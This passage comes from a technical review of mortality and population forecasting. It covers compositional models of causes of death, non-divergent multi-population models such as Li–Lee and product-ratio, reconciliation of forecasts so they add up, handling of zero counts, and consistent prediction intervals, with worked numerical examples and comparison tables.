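Deaths before age 75 fall by 153, and deaths after 75 rise by 153. Cancer deaths rise from 300 to 326, mostly because people who would have died young of heart disease now live long enough to get cancer.

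### The test on Japanese causes of death

Oeppen tested the model on Japanese data. Guan (2014), in *Multiple-Decrement Compositional Forecasting with the Lee-Carter Model*, recreated the test for women, using deaths from 1951 to 1990 to forecast up to 2040. Merging 40 causes of death into six groups and using 21 age groups gave 126 shares for each year.

A single index could not follow the curved path of deaths from strokes, so Guan used two. A third looked like random noise. A random walk with drift, which extends the average past change, produced abrupt bends where the forecasts began. Guan therefore followed Oeppen and chose a time-series model whose slope can change over time.

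Guan then checked forecasts for 1981 to 1990 against the data. A model fitted to the ten years before 1981 forecast almost flat lines for every cause, so it missed a fall in deaths from strokes and a rise in deaths from respiratory disease. Fitting the model to thirty years of data did not fix the forecasts for these two causes. The forecast shares always summed to one, but the model could not predict a change in the direction of a trend.

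However, more history does not always improve forecasts. Using Swedish life tables from 1751 to 2020, Shang and Haberman (2025) found in *Weighted compositional functional data analysis for modeling and forecasting life-table death counts* that short-term forecasts improved when recent years counted for more. In the lowest weighting they illustrate, the latest year gets 5% of the weight and each earlier year gets 5% less than the year after it.

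For French women, the shared indices account for most of the correlation between causes of death. Oeppen (2016), in *Forecasting Mortality by Cause of Death*, fitted the model to seven groups of causes from 1955 to 2008. The first index explains 82% of the variation, the second 7% and the third 3%. The correlations between the log-ratios of different causes ranged from 0.50 to 0.87 before fitting, but only from −0.10 to 0.12 among the model's errors.

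### Why forecasts by cause need not be pessimistic

Wilmoth showed that separate forecasts for each cause of death usually sum to more deaths than an all-cause forecast. *Compositional data analysis for modelling and forecasting mortality using the α-transformation* (Lim, Pathmanathan and Dabo-Niang, 2026) reports Oeppen's finding that compositional forecasts by cause are not necessarily more pessimistic than compositional forecasts by age alone.

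The fixed total explains part of the difference. In a life table, a rising cause of death can gain deaths only from other causes or ages, so it cannot add them without limit. The forecast can still be too pessimistic if it puts deaths at ages that are too young.

Whether that happens depends on the ages at which trends in causes of death diverge. With steady trends, forecasting by cause raises the figure most for age groups whose causes have very different trends, for the same reason as in Wilmoth's proof. Rescaling then removes the increase common to all ages. If causes diverge more among the young than among the old, deaths shift towards younger ages and life expectancy comes out lower than in the forecast by age alone, whereas more divergence among the old makes it higher. American drug deaths, which rose quickly among younger adults, could therefore make a compositional forecast pessimistic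 too.

### Three ways to make causes sum to all-cause mortality

The table compares the methods on the invented example from Wilmoth's argument, which has one falling and one rising cause of death. It gives the deaths each method forecasts for 2027, when the all-cause trend gives 100.

| Method | Falling cause | Rising cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trends | 35.7 | 83.3 | 119.0 |
| Compositional, all-cause total of 100 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 100.0 |
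| Reconciliation, equal weights | 29.4 | 77.0 | 106.3 |
| Constrained regression, all-cause total of 100 | 32.3 | 67.7 | 100.0 |

The compositional method divides the all-cause forecast in the ratio of the two trends, 3 to 7. Reconciliation spreads the gap of 19 deaths equally over three forecasts, so the total also rises. The last row is a simple version of constrained regression. It treats the logarithms of the two separate forecasts as data and uses least squares to find the smallest changes that make the deaths sum to 100. The bigger cause changes more because a given percentage cut there removes more deaths.

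*A forecast reconciliation approach to cause-of-death mortality modeling* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) applies reconciliation to American death rates by age from 1970 to 2015, divided into seven major causes. Death rates for different causes add up, so an ordinary summing matrix works at each age. The reconciled forecasts were more accurate than the originals, both for single causes and for all causes together. Adding groups of causes with similar mortality patterns improved accuracy further. The paper also uses the method to project mortality on the assumption that medicine eliminates certain causes.

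Constrained regression builds the adding-up rule into the model. Camarda and Durbán (2024), in *Cause-Specific Mortality Forecasting. A Constrained Penalized Regression Model*, applied it to American men and the five leading causes of death. They use Lagrange multipliers to find the best fit in which the causes sum to the all-cause figure. They recommend the method as clear and fast, which helps when running many scenarios.

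Part of the evidence for compositional models comes from Nigri and colleagues, who compared them directly with separate forecasts. They fitted several models to US deaths from 1989 to 2008 in six groups of causes, then forecast 2009 to 2023. One was a compositional model that extends Oeppen's, and two were versions of their own joint model, which forecasts the total and the shares together. The table gives the average error across the six groups.

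| Model | Do the causes add up? | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Lee–Carter models | No | 0.0083 | 0.0085 |
| Compositional | Yes | 0.0031 | 0.0054 |
| Joint, one index for total and shares | Yes | 0.0049 | 0.0047 |
| Joint, separate age and year effects | Yes | 0.0042 | 0.0053 |

Every coherent model was more accurate than the separate models, but much of the advantage came from the group of "other" causes, which the separate models forecast badly. When that group is excluded, the separate models were about as accurate for men as the best coherent model.

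The compositional model did far worse on all-cause mortality, with an error of 0.146 for women, compared with 0.009 for the best joint model. Nigri and colleagues attribute this to the model's design, since it models life-table deaths and they measured errors in death rates. That cannot fully explain the gap, because the model's errors for the six causes sum to only 0.019, and an error in a sum cannot exceed the sum of the errors in its parts. The all-cause figure must therefore come from a different calculation, and is little evidence of how well the model forecasts total mortality.

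### Zero counts

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single cell without deaths stops the calculation. Zeros are common when researchers divide deaths into narrow categories. *A Compositional Approach to Modelling Cause-specific Mortality with Zero Counts* (Dong, Shang and colleagues, 2025) splits heart disease into ten causes for England and Wales. Six of them had no deaths in at least one combination of age, sex and year between 2001 and 2016.

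Some zeros come from rounding. Published Swedish life tables show whole numbers of deaths, so the count for ages 110 and over is sometimes zero. Shang and Haberman avoided this by recalculating the tables to six decimal places.

Researchers usually replace real zeros with a small number. Lim and colleagues use half the smallest positive count and reduce the other shares in proportion. If 100 deaths divide into 0, 2 and 98, the shares become 0.0100, 0.0198 and 0.9702, which still sum to one and keep the ratio between the second and third. However, the substitute is arbitrary, and logarithms magnify small differences between substitutes. Replacing a zero with 0.05 deaths instead of 0.5 changes the logarithm by 2.3, as much as a fall from 1,000 deaths to 100.

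The α-transformation avoids logarithms. It raises each share to a power α between 0 and 1, rescales the results to sum to one, and then stretches them:

$$
z_i = \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\frac{D\,x_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j x_j^{\alpha}} - 1\right).
$$

With α = 0.5, the shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.493, −0.069 and −0.423, close to their centred log-ratios. Shares of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 become 1.30, 0.70 and −2, so the zero causes no difficulty. As α approaches 0, the result approaches the centred log-ratio. At α = 1, the method just shifts and stretches the original shares. (In practice a further rotation removes one number, since the three always sum to zero.)

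Dong and colleagues chose α by testing forecasts on earlier years, then forecast 2013 to 2016 for England and Wales and 2012 to 2021 for the United States. The table gives typical errors, in percentage points, in each cause and age group's share of all deaths.

| Treatment | England and Wales, men | England and Wales, women | US, men | US, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio, leaving out zeros | 0.178 | 0.213 | 0.337 | 0.382 |
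| Log-ratio, 0.25 deaths for each zero | 0.231 | 0.323 | 0.357 | 0.439 |
| Log-ratio, 0.5 deaths for each zero | 0.189 | 0.260 | 0.348 | 0.428 |
| α-transformation, chosen α | 0.182 | 0.163 | 0.288 | 0.252 |
| α = 1 | 0.281 | 0.167 | 0.344 | 0.269 |

The α-transformation was the most accurate in three columns and close to the best in the fourth. For women, however, the chosen values of α were 0.8 and 0.9. Using the shares without logarithms (α = 1) also beat every log-ratio version for women, probably because logarithms give tiny, erratic causes as much influence as large ones.

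The advantage is smaller when there are few zeros. Lim and colleagues compared the two transformations on all-cause life tables for 31 European populations, fitting the models to 1983–2010 and forecasting 2011–2018. The α-transformation was about as accurate as the other in most cases and more accurate in some. They replaced the zeros under both methods, so the difference in accuracy did not come from how each transformation handles zeros.

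The α-transformation lacks some mathematical properties of log-ratios, and a long-range forecast can fall below the lowest value that corresponds to a real share. Dong and colleagues set such forecasts to that lowest value, which is a share of zero.

Another remedy is to model the counts. In the joint model of Nigri and colleagues, each cause has a positive probability and the number of deaths is a random draw. If a cause has a probability of 0.1% and there are 500 deaths, there is about a 61% chance that it causes none of them, so a zero is an ordinary outcome. The model computes these probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum, as in the last step of the log-ratio method. It also allows the shares to vary more from year to year than random draws alone would produce.

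### The total still needs a forecast

Converting shares to counts requires a total. In a life table that total is always 100,000, but a health ministry that wants the actual number of cancer deaths also needs a population projection. As with scaling, any error in the total then passes to every part.

Piveteau and Tomas (2018), in *Mortality forecasting by Cause of Death and Basis Risk modelling*, forecast total mortality with a Lee–Carter model, then divide it among causes at each age with a compositional model. This lets a forecaster use the best available model to forecast the total, but information about causes cannot improve that forecast. For example, a forecaster who knows that smoking is declining would have to adjust the total by hand.

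The joint model of Nigri and colleagues lets the total death rate and the cause-of-death shares influence each other. The version that was more accurate for total mortality uses one yearly index to drive both. The other version, which has separate year effects, failed for French women even though its causes still summed exactly to its total. Its error for all-cause mortality was 0.283, against 0.007 for the one-index version.

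### Merging groups before forecasting

A compositional forecast depends on how the forecaster draws up the list of parts. Suppose the log-ratios of City, Coast and Hills have also changed by +0.1, 0 and −0.1 over the past ten years. The shares ten years ago were then 46.5%, 30.8% and 22.7%. A forecaster who merges Coast and Hills into "the rest" sees City rise from 46.5% to 50% and the rest fall from 53.5% to 50%. Extending the trends gives different shares for City:

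| Years ahead | City's share, three regions | City's share, Coast and Hills merged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| 50 | 66.2% | 67.0% |
| 100 | 78.4% | 80.4% |

Both sets of shares sum to one. They differ because, in the three-region forecast, Coast makes up a growing share of "the rest", so the decline of the rest slows down. In the merged forecast, the decline continues at the same pace.

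Leaving a region out causes no such difference when the trends are steady. A forecaster who ignores Hills and forecasts only the split between City and Coast gets the same ratio between those two as in the full forecast.

Merging causes of death also affects how well the model fits past data. Oeppen and Kjærgaard (2017), in *Forecasting Deaths from a Single Cause with Competing Risks*, modelled cancer deaths among French women with different groupings of the other causes. They measured the gap between the fitted and actual ages at death with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. For cancer, the divergence was 0.023 when they merged all other causes into one group. Separating one cause from that group made the fit slightly to substantially worse, with a divergence ranging from 0.024 for the miscellaneous "other diseases" to 0.032 for digestive diseases. For heart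 and circulatory disease, the best groupings with more detail fitted about as well as the simplest one.

A forecaster can avoid contradictions by forecasting the shares of one detailed set of groups and adding them up. For example, forecasting the shares of North women, North men, South women and South men together gives regional shares and shares by sex that always agree. Forecasting the regions in one compositional model and the sexes in another merges the four groups in two different ways, and neither forecast will generally match the sums from the detailed one.

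Shang and Haberman (2017), in *Reconciling forecasts of age distribution of death counts*, faced this problem with the 168 series for Japan, its regions, prefectures and sexes. They made a compositional forecast of each series, so that its deaths summed to 100,000 across ages, then reconciled the series with one another using bottom-up and optimal combination methods. Their summing matrix contains only 1s and 0s, but two life tables that each start with 100,000 newborns sum to 200,000 deaths, so the tables need weights to add up to a national one.

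Reconciliation can also stop deaths from adding up across ages. If the forecaster adjusts the series separately at each age and gives a prefecture's forecast more weight at age 60 than at age 80, the prefecture's deaths may no longer sum to 100,000. Using the same weights at every age preserves both sums, provided the starting totals of the tables already add up.

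## Can projections add up and still drift apart?

Adding up and staying together are separate properties, as two invented sets of forecasts show.

Suppose regions A and B each have a constant population of one million and 10,000 deaths a year. One forecaster expects the death rate to fall by 1% a year in A and 2% a year in B, and adds the regional deaths to get a national figure. Another expects both rates to fall by 1.5% a year, but a separate team forecasts that national deaths will fall by 1% a year. The table gives deaths in thousands.

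| Forecasts | Years ahead | A | B | A + B | National forecast | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own trends, then added | 60 | 5.47 | 2.98 | 8.45 | 8.45 | 1.84 |
| Own trends, then added | 120 | 2.99 | 0.89 | 3.88 | 3.88 | 3.38 |
| Common trend, nation separate | 60 | 4.04 | 4.04 | 8.08 | 10.94 | 1.00 |
| Common trend, nation separate | 120 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 3.26 | 5.99 | 1.00 |

If each region has its own trend, regional deaths always sum to the national figure, but the ratio between the regions' death rates grows without limit. If the regions share a common trend, the ratio stays constant, but after 60 years their deaths sum to almost 2,900 fewer than the national forecast.

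### A common trend and a departure that fades

In 2005 Nan Li and Ronald Lee added a common trend for the whole group to the Lee–Carter model:

$$
\ln m_{x,t,i} = B_x K_t + a_{x,i} + b_{x,i}\,k_{t,i} + \varepsilon_{x,t,i}.
$$

Here $m_{x,t,i}$ is the death rate at age *x* in year *t* in population *i*, and $a_{x,i}$ is the past average of its logarithm. $K_t$ is an index of mortality for the whole group, and $B_x$ measures how strongly the rate at each age responds to it. The index $k_{t,i}$ measures how far population *i* departs from the group, $b_{x,i}$ measures how strongly the rate at each age responds to that departure, and $\varepsilon_{x,t,i}$ is the error.

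To fit the model, the forecaster applies Lee–Carter to the group's average mortality to get $B_x$ and $K_t$. The forecaster then subtracts this common trend and each population's own average from that population's logged rates, and applies a singular value decomposition to the remainder to get $b_{x,i}$ and $k_{t,i}$.

The common trend keeps the populations together because it cancels when one rate is divided by another. Leaving out the errors, the ratio for populations *i* and *j* is

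$$
\ln\frac{m_{x,t,i}}{m_{x,t,j}} = a_{x,i} - a_{x,j} + b_{x,i}\,k_{t,i} - b_{x,j}\,k_{t,j}.
$$

Only the two departures change over time, so the ratio settles if they settle. Li and Lee proposed two ways to forecast them. An autoregressive model gradually returns each departure to a fixed level, usually zero. If a country's departure currently makes its death rate 22% higher than the common trend implies, and the departure shrinks by a tenth each year, the excess falls to 7% after ten years and under 1% after thirty. A random walk without drift instead holds the departure at its latest value, so the excess stays at 22%.

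Neither choice makes the death rates equal, since each population keeps its own average $a_{x,i}$. The model also fails if a population's departure has its own steady trend. Li and Lee acknowledged that such a departure may never settle, and forcing it to settle would ignore the data.

### The product-ratio method

Hyndman, Booth and Yasmeen (2013), in *Coherent Mortality Forecasting*, whose title uses "coherent" to mean non-divergent, separate what the groups share from what distinguishes them before any modelling starts. For *n* groups, they calculate

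$$
p_{x,t} = \left(m_{x,t,1}\, m_{x,t,2} \cdots m_{x,t,n}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad r_{x,t,i} = \frac{m_{x,t,i}}{p_{x,t}}.
$$

The "product" $p_{x,t}$ is the geometric mean of the groups' death rates at age *x*, and the "ratio" $r_{x,t,i}$ is group *i*'s death rate divided by the product. If women have 4 deaths per 1,000 and men have 9, the product is 6 and the ratios are 0.67 and 1.5. The method forecasts the products and ratios separately, then multiplies them to get each group's death rates. Forecasting them separately is reasonable because they are uncorrelated on a logarithmic scale if the groups' rates vary equally.

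Each forecast uses a few yearly indices multiplied by age patterns, as in Lee–Carter:

$$
\ln p_{x,t} = \mu_x + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\phi_{x,k} + e_{x,t}, \qquad
\ln r_{x,t,i} = \mu_{x,i} + \sum_l \gamma_{t,l,i}\,\psi_{x,l,i} + w_{x,t,i}.
$$

The $\mu$ terms are averages over time, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the yearly indices, $\phi$ and $\psi$ are their age patterns, and *e* and *w* are errors. The indices for the product, $\beta$, can trend. In Hyndman's example with the method's software, which uses French data for 1950 to 2006, the first index drifts down by 0.21 a year. The indices for the ratios, $\gamma$, must follow stationary models, which return to a fixed average, and this prevents divergence. If the product falls from 6 to 3 and the ratios stay the same, women have 2 deaths per 1,000 and men have 4.5.

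The product usually differs from the death rate of the whole population. In the example, the product is 6, but the overall rate is 6.5 if there are equal numbers of women and men. The method therefore produces no national forecast for the group forecasts to match, and a separate national forecast would usually be inconsistent with them.

Hyndman, Booth and Yasmeen tested the method on Swedish women and men and on Australian states. It was at least as accurate overall as separate forecasts, and its accuracy varied less between groups. Stats NZ, New Zealand's statistical office, adopted it for 100-year forecasts of death rates because it stops the forecasts for men and women from diverging (*Forecasting mortality in New Zealand*).

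### The compositional version

Bergeron-Boucher, Canudas-Romo and colleagues (2017), in *Coherent forecasts of mortality with compositional data analysis*, add Li and Lee's common trend to Oeppen's model of life-table deaths. Without errors, their forecast is

$$
d_{x,t,i} = 100{,}000 \times
\frac{\alpha_{x,i}\; e^{B_x K_t}\; e^{b_{x,i} k_{t,i}}}
{\sum_z \alpha_{z,i}\; e^{B_z K_t}\; e^{b_{z,i} k_{t,i}}}.
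$$

Here $d_{x,t,i}$ is the number of the 100,000 hypothetical newborns in country *i* who die at age *x*, and $\alpha_{x,i}$ is the geometric mean of that number over past years. The other symbols play the same roles as in Li and Lee's model, but their values differ because they describe shares of deaths, which the researchers analyse as centred log-ratios. The common factor $e^{B_xK_t}$ shifts deaths from younger to older ages in the same way in every country. The countries' projections stay together if $k_{t,i}$ settles, but again this is not guaranteed.

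Each country's deaths add up across ages, but the countries' deaths do not add up to a figure for the whole group. The 2017 study takes the common trend from an average that counts every country equally, so Ireland influences it as much as Germany.

### The comparison of 15 countries

Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues compared Lee–Carter and Oeppen's model with non-divergent versions of both, using women's mortality in 15 Western European countries. They fitted all four models to data from 1960–1994 and forecast life expectancy at birth for 1995–2011. They then refitted the models to 1960–2011 and forecast to 2050. The last column gives the gap between the highest and lowest national forecasts for 2050.

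| Model | Average error, ignoring direction (years) | Average error, forecast minus actual (years) | Countries where it was most accurate | Gap between countries in 2050 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee–Carter | 0.44 | −0.24 | 3 | 5.77 |
| Li–Lee | 0.38 | −0.16 | 3 | 2.68 |
| Compositional | 0.44 | +0.06 | 4 | 5.68 |
| Compositional, common trend | 0.38 | +0.19 | 5 | 2.84 |

The common trend reduced the average error of both kinds of model by about 0.06 years, but for Lee–Carter nearly all of the gain came from Denmark. Danish women's life expectancy had lagged behind and began to catch up around 1994. Li–Lee cut the error for Denmark from 1.06 to 0.27 years. In the other 14 countries, the average error was 0.39 years with Lee–Carter and 0.38 with Li–Lee.

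The Netherlands shows the opposite problem. Dutch women had above-average life expectancy before 1994, and the compositional model with a common trend forecast that they would stay above average, but they fell behind. The model's error was 0.76 years, compared with 0.31 without the common trend. It also tended to overestimate life expectancy, while the compositional model without a common trend was the least biased of the four models.

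Both non-divergent models also forecast death rates by age slightly better on average. But seventeen years is a short test for models meant to prevent implausible gaps after fifty years.

The gap between the 15 countries fell from 8.87 years in 1960 to 3.28 in 2011, mainly because Portugal caught up, but it had stayed at around 3.6 years since the 1980s. The separate models forecast that by 2050 it will widen by more than two years, while the non-divergent models forecast that it will narrow a little. The non-divergent forecasts are closer to the recent trend, though neither set matches it.

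### Is non-divergence a fact or an assumption?

Past trends give some support to the assumption that death rates in rich countries will not drift apart. Mortality in these countries has converged since the mid-twentieth century as trade, communication and medical technology spread. But a model that forces death rates to keep a steady ratio will forecast a steady ratio regardless of the data.

In Western Europe, women's advantage over men in life expectancy grew for most of the twentieth century, then began to shrink, around 1970 in the United Kingdom and in the late 1990s in Spain. In *Sex Differential Dynamics in Coherent Mortality Models*, Jallbjørn and Jarner (2022) used the Li–Lee and product-ratio models to make forecasts starting from past years when the gap was still widening almost everywhere. Nearly all the forecasts showed the gap narrowing.

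They explain this with a theorem. Under certain conditions, if the ratio of men's to women's death rates stays fixed while both fall, the gap in life expectancy first widens and then narrows. An artificial example shows why. Suppose the death rate is the same at every age, nobody lives past 100, and men's death rate is always 1.5 times women's.

| Women's deaths per 1,000 | Men's deaths per 1,000 | Women's life expectancy | Women's advantage (years) |
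|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 19.9 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 30 | 43.2 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 15 | 63.2 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 78.7 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 90.6 | 4.2 |

The gap between women's and men's life expectancy is small when mortality is very high, because both sexes die young, and when it is very low, because both live almost to the limit. With realistic age patterns for Western Europe, Jallbjørn and Jarner find that the gap typically peaks when women's life expectancy is between 30 and 50 years. In 1950 women's life expectancy already ranged from 61.0 years in Portugal to 73.6 in Iceland. A model with a fixed ratio of men's to women's death rates could therefore forecast little except a narrowing gap, even though women's death rates were falling faster than men's and the real gap was growing.

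Non-divergent models were introduced to demographers after the gap between men's and women's death rates had been narrowing for about two decades, so forecasts that kept the gap from widening indefinitely looked sensible. Later tests have also benefited from favourable timing. *Multipopulation mortality modelling and forecasting* (2021) fitted models to data from 1947–1996 and compared their forecasts for 1997–2016 with the actual ratio of men's to women's death rates. The non-divergent models followed this ratio more smoothly than the separate models did, but a test that started in 1960 might have favoured the separate models.

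Jallbjørn and Jarner expect the same problem wherever one group consistently has higher mortality than another, such as smokers and non-smokers. The life expectancy gap between the richest and poorest groups has been widening, and experts expect that to continue, but a non-divergent model may project that the gap will narrow from the first year. Their argument does not cover neighbouring countries of similar wealth, because none of them always has the lowest mortality. Non-divergence is easier to defend for those countries than for social classes within one country.

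### Gaps between US states

The Society of Actuaries' *Interstate Variations in Mortality in the United States, 1959-2018* finds that mortality in American states has mostly followed the national pattern, including the halt in progress around 2010. Yet the gap between the states with the longest and shortest life expectancy grew from 5.5 years in 1959 to 7.1 in 2019, according to PRB's *Liberal U.S. State Policies Linked to Longer Lives*. In 2019, life expectancy was 81.8 years in Hawaii and 74.7 in Mississippi.

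Li and Hyndman used data for 1969 to 2017 to forecast state and national death rates to 2027. They fitted a separate model to each state, then reconciled the results with bottom-up and minimum-trace methods. They conclude that inequality between states is likely to continue and that mortality will improve more slowly.

Han Li's related forecasts for ages 80 and over, which reconcile deaths and exposures, show how a gap can widen in forecasts that add up:

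| | 2017 | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest death rate | 7.99% (District of Columbia) | 7.38% (District of Columbia) |
| Highest death rate | 10.98% (Indiana) | 10.83% (Ohio) |
| Difference | 2.99 points | 3.45 points |
| Highest ÷ lowest | 1.37 | 1.47 |

The largest forecast improvements, of 10% or more, are in Georgia, Nevada and South Carolina. The rates are crude and cover everyone over 80, so a state's rate can rise simply because more of its residents are over 90.

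These gaps come from the state forecasts, which extend each state's own past, rather than from reconciliation. The adding-up rule only requires the states' deaths and exposures to match the national figures. The finding that inequality will continue is therefore only as reliable as the state models. Ten years is also too short to show that states will diverge without limit, because the gaps in a Li–Lee forecast can widen for a decade before states' departures from the common trend fade.

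A compromise is to pull the forecasts for neighbouring states towards one another without fixing the ratio between them. Li, Li and Panagiotelis (2023), in *Boosted mortality models with age and spatial shrinkage*, did this with a penalty on differences between nearby places and adjacent ages. On US male mortality from 1969 to 2019, the penalty on differences between places made state forecasts more accurate than the penalty on ages alone did.

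### Getting both properties

To get forecasts that add up without drifting apart, a forecaster can start with non-divergent base forecasts and reconcile them. Whether the reconciled forecasts remain non-divergent depends on the reconciliation method.

Suppose regions A and B each have a constant population of one million, with 10 deaths per 1,000 people a year in A and 8 in B. A non-divergent model lowers both rates by 1% a year, which keeps their ratio at 1.25. A separate national forecast lowers total deaths by 1.5% a year. After 100 years, the regional projections add up to about 6,590 deaths a year, while the national forecast is about 3,970.

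| How the forecaster closes the gap | A, deaths per 1,000 | B, deaths per 1,000 | A ÷ B after 100 years | A ÷ B in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the regions (bottom-up) | 3.66 | 2.93 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Scale both regions to the nation | 2.21 | 1.76 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Optimal combination, equal weights | 2.79 | 2.06 | 1.36 | 2.00 |
| Keep the nation, split the gap equally | 2.35 | 1.62 | 1.45 | no limit |

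Bottom-up leaves the regional death rates alone, and scaling multiplies both by the same factor, so neither changes the ratio between them. Equal weights remove the same number of deaths from each region, which is a larger percentage of B's deaths. This difference matters more as the gap between the national and regional forecasts grows relative to the number of deaths. Keeping the national figure and splitting the gap equally breaks non-divergence altogether and would eventually make B's death rate negative.

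Unequal weights can cause the same problem if they stay the same from year to year, because each region still gets a fixed share of the gap. Forecasters can prevent this by keeping the gap from growing relative to the rates. If the national forecast also fell by 1% a year but started 5% too low, optimal combination with equal weights would move the ratio from 1.25 to 1.26 and leave it there. One way to do this is to use the common trend $B_xK_t$ for the national series as well as the regional ones, then reconcile the remaining gap. The national death rate will still shift if people move between regions with different rates, but this effect fades once the regions' shares of the population stabilize.

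Scaling can also make projections for women and men diverge without making regions diverge. Offices such as the ONS scale local deaths separately by sex, applying one factor to men in every region and another to women. This leaves the ratios between regions unchanged within each sex. But if the national forecasts for women and men drift apart, scaling adds the same drift to every region.

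## How can the uncertainty of the parts and the total be made consistent?

A 95% prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome 95 times in 100. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, it extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the forecast, where the standard error is the typical size of the error. Reconciliation makes the forecasts at the centre of these intervals add up, but the ends generally don't, because the regions rarely all reach the top of their intervals together.

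### Correlation and the error in a total

Suppose a country has ten regions, each with a million people and a forecast with a standard error of 10,000. The standard error of the national total depends on how closely the regional errors move together. For *n* regions with the same standard error σ and the same correlation ρ between every pair, it is

$$
\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sigma\sqrt{n\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}.
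$$

| Correlation between every pair | Standard error of the total | Half-width of its 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 31,600 | 62,000 |
| 0.3 | 60,800 | 119,000 |
| 1 (errors move together) | 100,000 | 196,000 |

The half-width of an interval is the distance from the forecast to either end. Each region has a half-width of 19,600, so the ten add up to 196,000. That sum is the correct half-width for the total only in the last row. If the regions' errors are independent, it is more than three times the correct value.

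Even a modest correlation matters when there are many areas. In the earlier example of 100 districts with unrelated errors of 10%, the error in the total was 1%. A correlation of 0.3 raises it to 5.5%, and adding more districts would barely reduce it.

Regional errors are positively correlated when a national event, such as a fall in fertility or a change in immigration rules, affects every region. Errors in forecasting moves between regions make the correlation more negative, because they cancel out in the total.

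Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, measured the gap between the sum of the regional 95th percentiles and the 95th percentile of the national total, using quarterly forecasts of domestic tourism in 76 Australian regions. The typical gap was 1.6 times the width of the national 90% interval, which implies that the regional standard errors summed to about four times the national one. They also prove that no linear reconciliation method, including MinT, can make percentiles other than the median add up for every set of normal forecasts.

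Medians can fail to add up too. Suppose two regions each have an independent 30% chance of gaining 10,000 people from a new town, and otherwise gain nobody. The median gain is zero in each region, but the chance that neither town goes ahead is 49%, so the median gain for the two regions together is 10,000. The mean gains do add up, at 3,000 for each region and 6,000 for both, so an office that wants its central figures to sum should publish means.

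### Simulating whole futures

Forecasters can make the uncertainty consistent by simulating complete futures, each with a figure for every region and a total equal to the sum of those figures. They then calculate an interval for each region and for the total from all the simulated futures. Here are five invented futures for North and South, in millions.

| Future | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
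| 1 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| Mean | 4.2 | 6.4 | 10.6 |
| Highest | 4.4 | 6.6 | 10.7 |

In every future, the regional figures sum to the total, and the regional means sum to the mean total. The highest regional figures sum to 11.0 million, but they come from different futures, and the total never exceeds 10.7 million. A real application uses thousands of futures and takes percentiles instead of the highest and lowest values.

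The simulated futures must reproduce the correlation between regions. If the forecaster simulates each region separately, the simulated errors are independent, and the interval for the total is too narrow whenever the real errors are positively correlated. One remedy is to pick a past year at random and apply that year's forecast errors to every series at once. This needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. *Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation for general linearly constrained multiple time series* (2023) covers both methods of this kind and methods that assume a known distribution.

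Simulating only the regions and adding them gives a bottom-up projection. To use a separate national forecast as well, the forecaster simulates all the series and reconciles each simulated future with the optimal combination formula. The table shows the effect for the nation and regions A and B from the compound growth example, with independent errors and standard errors of 60, 80 and 40 thousand respectively. Figures are in thousands, with 95% half-widths.

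| Series | Base forecast | Reconciled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 2,695.7 ± 117.6 | 2,731.6 ± 97.7 |
| A | 1,811.4 ± 156.8 | 1,747.5 ± 105.0 |
| B | 1,000.0 ± 78.4 | 984.0 ± 72.8 |

All three intervals become narrower because each series now draws on two forecasts. The half-widths for A and B sum to 177.8 thousand, much more than the nation's 97.7 thousand. Reconciliation gives the regional errors a correlation of −0.44. The national forecast limits the sum of the regions, so when A is unusually high, B tends to be low.

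The narrower intervals are reliable only if the standard errors used to compute them are accurate. Their width does not depend on how far apart the base forecasts were. If the national forecast and the sum of the regional forecasts had differed by 500 thousand instead of 115.7 thousand, the half-widths would be the same, even though a gap that large would suggest that the standard errors were too small.

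### The bootstrap for infant mortality

A bootstrap measures uncertainty by generating many artificial versions of the data or of the future. Shang and Smith (2013) used one for Australian infant deaths by state and sex in *Grouped time-series forecasting with an application to regional infant mortality counts*. They fitted a model to each of the 16 detailed series, simulated each one's future many times and added the simulated deaths to get the totals.

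The 80% intervals contained between 64% and 75% of the actual figures for 1994 to 2003, depending on how far ahead they forecast. The shortfall was statistically significant only at five years, but coverage was below 80% at every horizon. The simulations assumed that the chosen model for each series was correct and that errors in different states were independent. Both assumptions tend to make intervals too narrow.

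Shang's later work on infant death rates addresses both problems. It has five steps:

1. Create 100 alternative histories with a maximum entropy bootstrap, which draws new values and arranges them in the order of the originals. The year with the highest rate stays the highest, so series that rose and fell together still do.
2. Choose and fit a new ARIMA model for every series in each history, so that the choice of model varies too.
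3. Simulate 100 futures from each history, for exposures as well as death rates.
4. Reconcile every simulated future through the matrix of exposure shares.
5. Take the 80% interval from each group of 100 futures, then average the 100 intervals.

The last step discards some of the uncertainty that the first two steps add. If one history gives an interval of 4 to 6 deaths per 1,000 births and another gives 6 to 8, averaging their endpoints gives 5 to 7, but an interval containing 80% of the futures from both would run from about 4.3 to 7.7.

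Shang produced intervals only for the bottom-up method and for optimal combination with equal weights. Unequal weights depend on an estimated error matrix, and the uncertainty of that estimate is hard to measure.

### Moving futures or selecting them

Reconciliation moves each simulated future to the nearest one in which A and B add up to the nation. Another approach, called conditioning, is to simulate the nation, A and B separately and keep only the futures in which the nation almost exactly equals A plus B. If the errors are normally distributed and the reconciliation weights match their covariance, the two approaches give the same distribution.

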